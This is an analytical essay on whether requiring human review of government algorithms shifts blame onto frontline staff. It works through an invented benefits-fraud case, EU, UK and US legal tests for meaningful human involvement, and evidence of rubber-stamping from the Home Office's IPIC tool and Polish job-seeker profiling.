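# Human Review of Government Algorithms and the Shifting of Blame to Frontline Staff

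## Who takes part in an algorithm-assisted public decision, and the claim about blame

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which families a child-protection worker investigates and whom the police treat as a suspect. Some of these systems flag mismatches between two databases, and others use statistical models to score people for risk. When the stakes are high, governments often allow such a system only if a person reviews its output before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a "human in the loop". Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's system is likely to have a high impact, as Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

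The condition seems like a sensible compromise because an algorithm treats like cases alike, while an official can respond to a case that its designers never foresaw. Critics argue that it also protects the agency that adopted the system and the company that built it, because when the system harms someone, there is always an official who signed the decision and can be blamed. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who controls each part of the process, which is easiest to see by following one decision from start to finish.

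### One fraud flag, from vendor to claimant

The case that follows is invented, and so are its numbers.

A software vendor sells a fraud-detection system to a benefits agency. The vendor's engineers decide which records the system compares and which past cases count as fraud when they train the model. They pick cases in which the agency recovered money. This is a rough stand-in for fraud, since some of those claimants had made honest mistakes and others paid because they did not know how to appeal. The engineers also match wage records by the employer's registered name, so when a firm changes its name mid-year, the software counts one job as two. Finally, they design the screen, which shows a score out of 100 and the words "undeclared income", but not the wage records behind them.

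Agency leaders, the officials who choose and configure the system, next decide whether to use it at all. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data-protection authorities, resolved that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system, and that the decision whether to use a system stays with the organisation. The leaders then set the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. Of the agency's 100,000 claimants, 1,000 are committing fraud. With the threshold at 90, a monthly run flags 400 of them and 400 honest people. At 80, it flags 700 of them and 2,100 honest people. The lower threshold catches more fraud but raises the share of wrong flags from half to three quarters.

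The threshold also determines the workload. The agency has five clerks, who each work 20 days a month, seven hours a day. At a threshold of 90, each clerk gets eight flags a day and has about 52 minutes for each. The leaders, under pressure to recover money, choose 80, which gives each clerk 28 flags a day and 15 minutes for each. A proper check takes 40 minutes, because the clerk has to ring the employer and read the payslips. The lower threshold therefore makes the flags less reliable and leaves too little time to check them, so clerks stop doing proper checks without being told to. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", and oversight is a problem of organisational design before it is one of interface design.

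One flag concerns a warehouse worker with a score of 84, whose employer changed its name in June. It goes to a clerk, who is the frontline operator in this case, meaning the official who receives the system's output and signs or acts on it. The clerk can confirm the flag or override it by departing from that output. The clerk confirms it, although one phone call would expose the mistake. The clerk cannot see the wage records, move the threshold or hire a colleague, and would have to give a written reason to override the flag but only has to click to confirm it.

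Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could override it. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Outsiders seldom learn of such pressures. A public register of algorithms describes Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits, as leaving the final decision to caseworkers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept what looks like a neutral result.

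The warehouse worker loses her benefit and receives a demand for repayment. She has the least control of anyone involved. She can appeal only if she understands the letter. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), research on human oversight has tended to neglect people in her position and concentrate on the professional who uses the system.

A human in the loop is usually defined as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, which makes the clerk the only one here. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), by three American law professors, adopts this definition because legislators tend to think that way, but calls it misleading. People also choose the training data, frame the question that the system answers and act on the result. Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on where someone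 draws the loop. A lift, for example, has one if its task includes choosing the floor, but not if its task is only to travel between floors.

EU law also places duties on parties other than the clerk. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, quotes the AI Act provision that classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the vendor must design such a system so that a person can understand, override and stop it, and the agency must assign competent, trained staff with sufficient authority to oversee it.

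### Causing, answering for and paying for a harm

Someone who asks who was "responsible" for the warehouse worker's loss may mean any of five things, and the answers differ.

*Causing* the loss is the broadest of these. She would have kept her money if the engineers had matched employers by tax number, the leaders had kept the threshold at 90, or the clerk had made the call. They all caused the loss, and so did the employer that changed its name, though nobody would blame the employer for doing so.

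*Moral responsibility* is narrower and concerns whether a person deserves criticism for what happened, which normally depends on what they knew and could have done. A clerk who skipped the call with 52 minutes available may deserve more criticism than one who had only 15. Crootof and colleagues similarly suggest that a reviewer with "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision might legitimately bear responsibility for it.

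*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. People can be accountable for things they didn't cause. For example, a new head of the agency has to answer to legislators for the fraud system even if a predecessor bought it.

*Blame* is condemnation by other people. A newspaper, a minister or the warehouse worker herself may condemn the clerk, and they may be wrong about how much the clerk could have done. *Legal liability* is whatever a court or statute imposes. Depending on the country, the agency might have to compensate the worker even if no individual in it behaved badly, and a clerk who did behave badly might pay nothing.

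Critics object that the vendor and agency leaders have most of the control over the decision, but the frontline clerk gets the blame and sometimes the liability. Madeleine Clare Elish would call the clerk a "moral crumple zone".

### Why rules put a person in the chain

Legislators rarely specify what they want the reviewer to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles legislators might intend, and a single reviewer can fill several at once.

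The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct the system's results. A reviewer can fix a factual error such as the double-counted job, adjust a result for circumstances that the system has no data on, or counteract a bias. Michigan's unemployment agency offers some evidence that this helps. An audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings its MIDAS system made without a human were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were still wrong, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

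A reviewer can also provide resilience, by taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down. The reviewer may justify the decision to the claimant by giving reasons for it, or protect the claimant's dignity, on the view that a person facing a serious decision deserves to have another person make it. As an interface, the reviewer enters the claimant's details and explains the system's jargon. A reviewer may add friction, slowing the process down so that mistakes spread less quickly, or provide accountability by answering for the outcome. The remaining two roles have little to do with the quality of the decision. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job, and a "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

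In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, some officials called for a human in the loop so that someone would remain accountable. One said that AI should not make decisions affecting benefit payments or claims at all. They could also point to a case in which human review had caught an error. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

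The powers a reviewer needs depend on the role. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result. A reviewer who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them, and one who absorbs liability only has to be present. If a rule requires "human review" without stating its purpose, an agency can therefore comply by providing a reviewer who is merely present.

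Crootof and colleagues trace much of this vagueness to a habit they call the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at". In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed routine and repetition as strengths of machines, and improvising as a strength of people. The list still shapes policy. A legislator worries that an algorithm is rigid, recalls that people are flexible, and adds a person. But the legislator wrongly assumes that the person will keep doing what people do well once an algorithm is in use. The clerks in the invented agency used to interview claimants and piece together their circumstances. Now they check a stream of scores for occasional errors. This takes sustained vigilance, which people are known to be bad at, and their old skills fade with disuse.

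*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was more accurate than the people. The combination brought gains when the AI was not more accurate. This is not a reason to remove the clerk. Crootof and colleagues see many roles for humans in these systems, and want legislators to state the reviewer's purpose and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the screen, the training and the workload.

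### The argument in four premises

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, gave the policy argument about blame its fullest form. It has four premises:

1. Rules permit an agency to use the system on condition that a person reviews its output.
2. Reviewers cannot reliably catch the system's errors.
3. The condition still makes the system easier to adopt and to defend.
4. When harm follows, the public, managers or courts treat the reviewer as the decider, so the people who chose and built the system escape.

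Green supports the opening premise with a survey of 41 policies, and the claim about errors with experiments and field studies. He concedes that better training and design could probably improve on those results, but says how far they could do so is an open empirical question. From the failure to catch errors, he infers that human review gives a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt systems that should not be in use. Human review also lets governments and vendors "have it both ways" by promoting a system as better than human judgement, then answering its critics by pointing to the human who checks it. In the United States, most successful legal challenges to government algorithms have attacked the procedure behind a decision, and Crootof and colleagues observe that including a human makes such challenges harder.

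Green thinks that requiring human review would do damage even if reviewers caught the errors, because an accurate system can still violate rights or extend surveillance, and reliable review would make it harder to argue that the agency should never have bought it. This is a fair point about adoption, but it gives less support to the claim about blame, since managers would have little to punish a clerk for if the clerk caught the mistakes.

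The premise about blame also uses the word "so" to join two claims, that the reviewer takes the blame and that agency leaders and vendors avoid it. The first can be true without the second, because an agency can discipline a clerk, pay compensation and lose its director over the same scandal. Green, writing about a wrongful arrest in Detroit, distinguishes the operators "most proximate" to the harm from the police chief and vendors, whom he considers "more substantively responsible". Supporting the premise requires cases in which the people nearest the harm took the blame and the others did not. In its notes for a 2024 *IPEN event on Human oversight of automated decision-making*, the EDPS asserted that this happens often but gave no count.

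None of the four premises requires bad faith. A liability shield here means any effect of a review requirement that protects an agency or vendor from blame or legal liability, whether or not anyone intended it. The legislators may have wanted to protect claimants, and the agency leaders may sincerely believe that their clerks will catch the mistakes. Wilson and colleagues make a stronger accusation, which they call "humanwashing" after "greenwashing", that people use the phrase "human in the loop" chiefly to make a system look as good as possible. Proving that requires evidence of motive. The weaker claim requires only incentives, and the same EDPS notes describe one that acts on the clerk. An operator who accepts a wrong output seems not to have understood the system's limits, but one who rejects a correct output may be judged even more harshly for ignoring a clear warning. A clerk who has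 15 minutes and cannot see the wage records therefore has good reason to confirm the flag.

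## When the law counts a decision as human

Like Canada, Washington State makes human review a condition of using some algorithms. Green cites its rule that public agencies may use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

Under European data-protection law, by contrast, an agency can sometimes let a system decide with nobody reviewing it, but the agency then owes extra safeguards to the people affected. It may be able to avoid those safeguards by adding a reviewer. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British practice by LOTI and Shoosmiths, distinguishes between human review as a factor in whether a decision is "solely automated" and human review as a compliance task in its own right. How much an agency gains by adding a reviewer depends on how much the reviewer must do before the law treats the decision as human.

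### What 41 policies require

Green found his 41 documents by searching for recent laws on AI and privacy, reading academic and news coverage, and collecting manuals, policies and court cases on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He then looked for the central principle of human oversight in each one and sorted the documents into three groups by their wording.

| Approach | Laws, passed or proposed | Official guidance | Documents on risk-assessment tools | Total |
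|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Of the 23 laws, 20 restrict only "solely" automated decisions, which Green ranks as the least demanding approach. Read literally, such a law stops applying as soon as any person takes part, so an agency could escape it by having someone click a button. Seven documents close this gap in principle by requiring "meaningful" human input, but only two of them are laws, and Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven. Together, they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

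One of the documents that stress discretion is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that is the influence that worried the court. The ruling is still a clear example of the kind of rule he has in mind, since the court accepted the tool on the grounds that judges were free to disagree with it.

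The survey is good evidence of how policymakers word these rules, but weaker evidence of how common each approach is. Green sought out documents on the American risk tools because the tools were controversial, rather than sampling at random, and those documents make up ten of the 14 that stress discretion. The 20 "solely" laws are also not independent of one another. Eleven are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its counterpart for criminal law enforcement, or national laws that implement the GDPR, and Green describes the rest as "GDPR-style". A weakness in the GDPR's wording is therefore likely to appear in many other countries' laws.

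### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles of the GDPR entitle them to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

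If the invented benefits agency were in the EU and its software stopped the warehouse worker's payments automatically, the agency would need a law that permits this and protects her. If a clerk confirmed each flag, the agency could argue that Article 22 does not apply. The worker would then keep her ordinary data-protection rights and any appeal that benefits law gives her, but lose the special rights under Article 22. Companies have a similar incentive to avoid the article. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

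Regulators rejected the crudest version of this argument early. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data-protection authorities, advised that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advised that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Both bodies warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret, because a clerk who confirms 99 flags in 100 may not be checking them, or nearly all the flags may be right.

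The Court of Justice of the European Union approached the problem differently in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender rejected an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted different factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

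The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22 because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

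The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation calculate the score and another sign the decision. A bank employee's signature doesn't make a loan refusal a human decision if the refusal follows from an automated score. The case concerned private lending, but Article 22 covers public bodies too. If clerks at the benefits agency confirmed nearly every flag above 80, the worker could argue that her score of 84 was the decision.

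She could not be sure of winning, because the Court did not define "strongly" or set a rate of agreement that would meet the test. If a clerk reads the file and still follows the score 95 times in 100, a court could rule either way. The Court also did not specify what a reviewer has to do for the review to count. Many public systems only select people for investigation, and a court would first have to decide whether being investigated affects someone as significantly as being refused a loan.

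### Britain's statutory test

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to decisions taken before that date. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

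Article 22A now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so merely clicking to approve a decision is no longer enough to make it count as human, even on a literal reading. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision by solely automated means must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These decisions need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

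Britain's definition is stricter than the GDPR's wording, but whether a decision meets it matters less. A benefits agency that uses no sensitive data can automate a decision openly if it provides the four safeguards, so it has less to gain from a sham reviewer. The incentive to use one is stronger when a claim involves disability or illness, because the agency may then need legal authority to fully automate the decision.

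Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. A government could use this power to rule out token review, or to approve a review that a court might have found inadequate.

The police and the intelligence services have their own rules. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the case.

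The regulator's current account of meaningful involvement is a draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March. Under the draft, the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

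The ICO expects this in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies the system to a particular person. So for this purpose, only the clerk's review can make the decision human, even if a scholar would include the engineers and agency leaders behind the fraud system in the loop.

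One of the ICO's examples is less demanding than its list. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement but does not say whether the manager spoke to the employee, checked that the clock was working or spent more than a moment on the file. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

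Organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers describes employers who did not realise this, which suggests confusion more than deliberate evasion. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

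Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

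The committee's standard is not law, but it is harder to meet than the ICO's, because a clerk who sees a score of 84 before opening the file has already lost some independence. The committee also called for an AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

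### "A principal basis" in the United States

American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing.

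OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud in government services. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a use does not meet the definition. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a reviewer should not be enough to remove a use from the category.

Much depends on what "a principal basis" means. The Biden administration used the same phrase in an earlier memorandum, and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that it covers any important factor in a decision, even if another factor mattered more. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control and immigration enforcement, read it more narrowly. In many cases, DHS appeared to treat a tool as harmless to rights if a human reviewed its output.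 For example, it exempted a border system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles because an agent looks at the output before acting.

In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses DHS of still avoiding the high-impact label for its immigration tools on the grounds that a human always reviews the output before acting. The entries that journalists have reported from DHS's mandatory public inventory of its AI uses support only part of this accusation.

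Hendrix (2026) counts 238 uses in the January 2026 inventory, in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. DHS labelled 55 of them high-impact, 134 not high-impact, and 49 "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". It rebutted OMB's presumption almost as often as it accepted the high-impact label. For active uses alone, the figures are 51, 108 and 46, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

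But DHS did not do so for all its immigration tools. It listed Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by face or fingerprint, as high-impact. Its stated reasons for exempting other tools also differ from the one Froude gives. FedScoop found that DHS justified most of the exemptions by saying that the tool played a supporting role in a decision.

The exempted group includes ELITE, a tool Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS justifies the exemption by saying that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a tool that fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. ICE uses it to find places where many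 potential targets may be. If "a principal basis" means an important factor, a map that helps officers choose where to go surely qualifies. DHS has a better case if the phrase means the main reason for detaining a particular person, since officers may have had independent grounds for pursuing that person.

Froude's other main example is a network of surveillance towers, which DHS exempts because the AI "merely alerts" agents to what it detects. She replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Her argument is persuasive because OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and sending armed agents to meet someone is an action. The inventory is good evidence that DHS uses the vague phrase "a principal basis" to avoid safeguards. It is weaker evidence that human review is still the usual excuse, as it seems to have been under the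 earlier memorandum.

According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS moved a few uses out of the high-impact category when it updated the inventory in July. For one of them, a mobile identity tool for travellers, it gave no justification and erased its earlier risk-management entries. It also moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool into the high-impact category.

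A high-impact label did not guarantee protection either. ICE was already using Mobile Fortify in January, before completing an impact assessment or setting up an appeal process.

In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, gave a more demanding reading of "principal basis". In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should ask what actually justified the decision. If an official examined an applicant's documents and would have reached the same result from them, the official's own review justified it. If officials approve AI outputs without examining the record, the use of AI is high-impact despite the "nominal review step".

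This comes close to a legal definition of a rubber stamp, but it covers only hiring, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Agencies also decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact. Kupor opens the memo by warning that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, which gives officials some encouragement to decide that a use is not high-impact.

### Duties that a reviewer does not remove

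Agencies have less to gain from adding a reviewer under the EU's AI Act. A person's approval of each output does not remove a system from the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems that assess eligibility for benefits. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, an exemption that resembles DHS's reasoning about ELITE, but it does not exempt systems that profile people.

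Article 14 applies to the provider, which in the benefits example is the vendor. The design should let a person understand, override and stop the system, and should also help that person interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control.

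Article 26 applies to the deployer, which here is the agency. The agency must assign qualified staff to oversee the system, give them the necessary support, follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The warehouse worker would be entitled to this notice even if a clerk had carefully reviewed her flag.

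The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in listed uses such as benefits. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027.

### Full authority and thirty seconds

Suppose the leaders of the benefits agency respond to criticism by letting clerks cancel any flag without giving a reason, and also cut the time for each case to 30 seconds. A clerk now gets through 840 cases in a seven-hour day and typically cancels four flags. Because the clerk has complete authority to cancel flags but almost no time to review them, the tests give different answers about who is making the decisions.

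| Test | What settles the matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Whether a human makes the final decision | Satisfied |
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Whether any person took part | Human decision |
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Whether the review was more than a token gesture | Probably solely automated |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the outcome draws on the score | The score is probably the decision |
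| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft | Whether there was meaningful involvement in this case | Probably solely automated |
| UK rule for intelligence services | Whether a human had an opportunity to intervene | Not entirely automated |
| M-25-21, on OPM's reading | What supplied the justification | High-impact |
| EU AI Act | Whether the use is on the high-risk list | Covered with or without the clerk |

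Thirty seconds may be enough if the clerk only has to confirm that the name and date of birth on a flag match the claimant's, but finding the warehouse worker's double-counted job takes 40 minutes and a call to her employer. A court would therefore have to compare the time available with the time a proper check requires, and none of these rules sets a minimum time. The four cancellations don't show whether the checks were adequate either, unless someone rechecks a sample of the other 836 to see how many were wrong.

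The AI Act covers the system regardless of how much time the clerk has. Under the Act, the 30 seconds would be evidence of whether the agency gave the clerk the support that Article 26 requires for the person overseeing the system.

The worker would struggle to prove any of this. Her letter says, correctly, that a member of staff made the decision, and she has no reason to suspect that the timings in the agency's logs matter. The ICO's draft advises organisations to record how the human was involved, but does not specify that the record should show how long the review took or which documents the clerk opened.

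## What makes a review a rubber stamp, and whether reviewers catch machine errors

The agency's logs could show that a clerk had no chance to check a flag, but not whether the clerk would have found the mistake with more time. Green's premise that reviewers cannot reliably catch a system's errors covers both clerks who cannot check and clerks who check but still miss the error. An agency can hire more staff to give clerks time to check, but that will not help much if reviewers who are well placed to check also miss the errors.

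### What a reviewer needs

A rubber stamp is an approval by someone who lacks the authority, time, information or competence to reject the output, or who has all of these and doesn't use them. In the invented fraud system, a clerk without authority can find the double-counted job and still have to confirm the flag. A clerk without time doesn't phone the employer. A clerk who sees a score but no wage records has nothing to check, however much time the agency allows. A clerk who has the records but doesn't know that the software matches firms by name may repeat its mistake and count two company names as two jobs.

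Having plenty of one condition does not make up for lacking another. A review can also be a real check on some errors but not others, since the clerk who could never find the double-counted job might easily notice a wrong date of birth on a flag. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

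A reviewer may have everything on this list and still approve whatever the screen shows, because disagreeing takes more time and effort than agreeing. Suppose one of the benefits clerks, with 28 flags to clear in a day, spends 40 minutes on a proper check and five more writing the reason for an override. That leaves less than 14 minutes for each of the other 27. The careful clerk falls behind, while a colleague who confirms every flag finishes early with a clean record.

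### Accepting and rejecting in the Home Office's IPIC

A British Home Office tool has this kind of imbalance, according to the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained some of its training materials. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies rules to immigration records and suggests which action a caseworker should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects the suggestion. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that caseworkers have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

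The Home Office describes the tool differently. It told the Information Commissioner that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject any action they think inappropriate. Accepting a suggestion does not start the action, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). But the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents under freedom of information law, and deciding that didn't require observing caseworkers.

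The two accounts are mostly compatible. A department can encourage rejections in its user guide and still make them more work than acceptances. It can also have no target for acceptances and still press staff to clear a backlog, the pressure Privacy International describes. The extra step in the casework system protects a migrant only if the person who takes it looks at the case again rather than copying the suggestion across.

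The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office says that the tool only helps to prioritise cases, and denies that it recommends whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and returns. The Commissioner, who saw the unredacted documents, did not agree that the guide showed a broader use.

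There is a decent argument for asking officials to explain rejections, because the explanations can show managers where the rules go wrong and the requirement discourages officials from overriding the tool out of prejudice. An agency could keep those benefits and remove the imbalance by asking for reasons for acceptances as well, although busy staff would probably paste in a stock sentence. Privacy International's evidence is about the tool's design, so it gives good reason to suspect rubber-stamping but doesn't measure how many bad suggestions officials let through.

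### Polish counsellors and the profile they rarely changed

Poland's labour ministry counted how often staff disagreed with its profiling tool for job seekers. The tool scored answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight from existing records, and a counsellor asked the rest and chose the closest answers from fixed lists. The tool put about a third of the unemployed in the lowest of its three profiles, which excluded them from most job programmes. They had no right of appeal.

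*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Many of them evidently knew how to change profiles but nearly always chose not to.

The software discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to type a justification for each change, and they saw a warning in green that the system registered every change, which the ministry could then inspect. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December of that year the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej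 Niklas names lack of time as the main reason counsellors rarely overrode the software, along with fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision.

Misplaced trust in the computer doesn't seem to explain much of this. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff can evidently accept the results of a tool they think little of if challenging it is slow and might get them into trouble. In many areas the computer's result was effectively final, while in others counsellors treated it as one part of a wider assessment.

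Counsellors made some of the few overrides for reasons other than correcting the software. Under their training materials, they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers given. The ministry worried that unemployed people would give false answers to get services they weren't entitled to, so it intended the override partly as a way to catch them.

The 0.58 per cent also leaves out most of the counsellors' power, which they used before the software calculated anything. Some questions were so ambiguous that counsellors rephrased them. One question asked what made it hard to find work, and its 22 listed answers did not include homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the trouble was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure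 the person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they couldn't correct them. A counsellor who has just misread someone's situation is also badly placed to notice the mistake when the resulting profile appears a few minutes later.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against profiling in 2018, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019. The court objected that the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data the tool could use. The ruling was not based on the quality of the counsellors' review.

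### What thirty overrides can mean

An override rate is of little use for judging a review unless we know how many errors the system made, so the counsellors' rate of 0.58 per cent does not prove that their review was worthless. Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and clerks override 30. If 20 of those overrides are correct, the clerks have approved 80 wrong flags and cancelled ten sound ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the same 30 overrides could catch every error.

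| Situation | Wrong flags | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors signed off | Sound flags cancelled | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review of a poor system | 100 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Strong review of a better system | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
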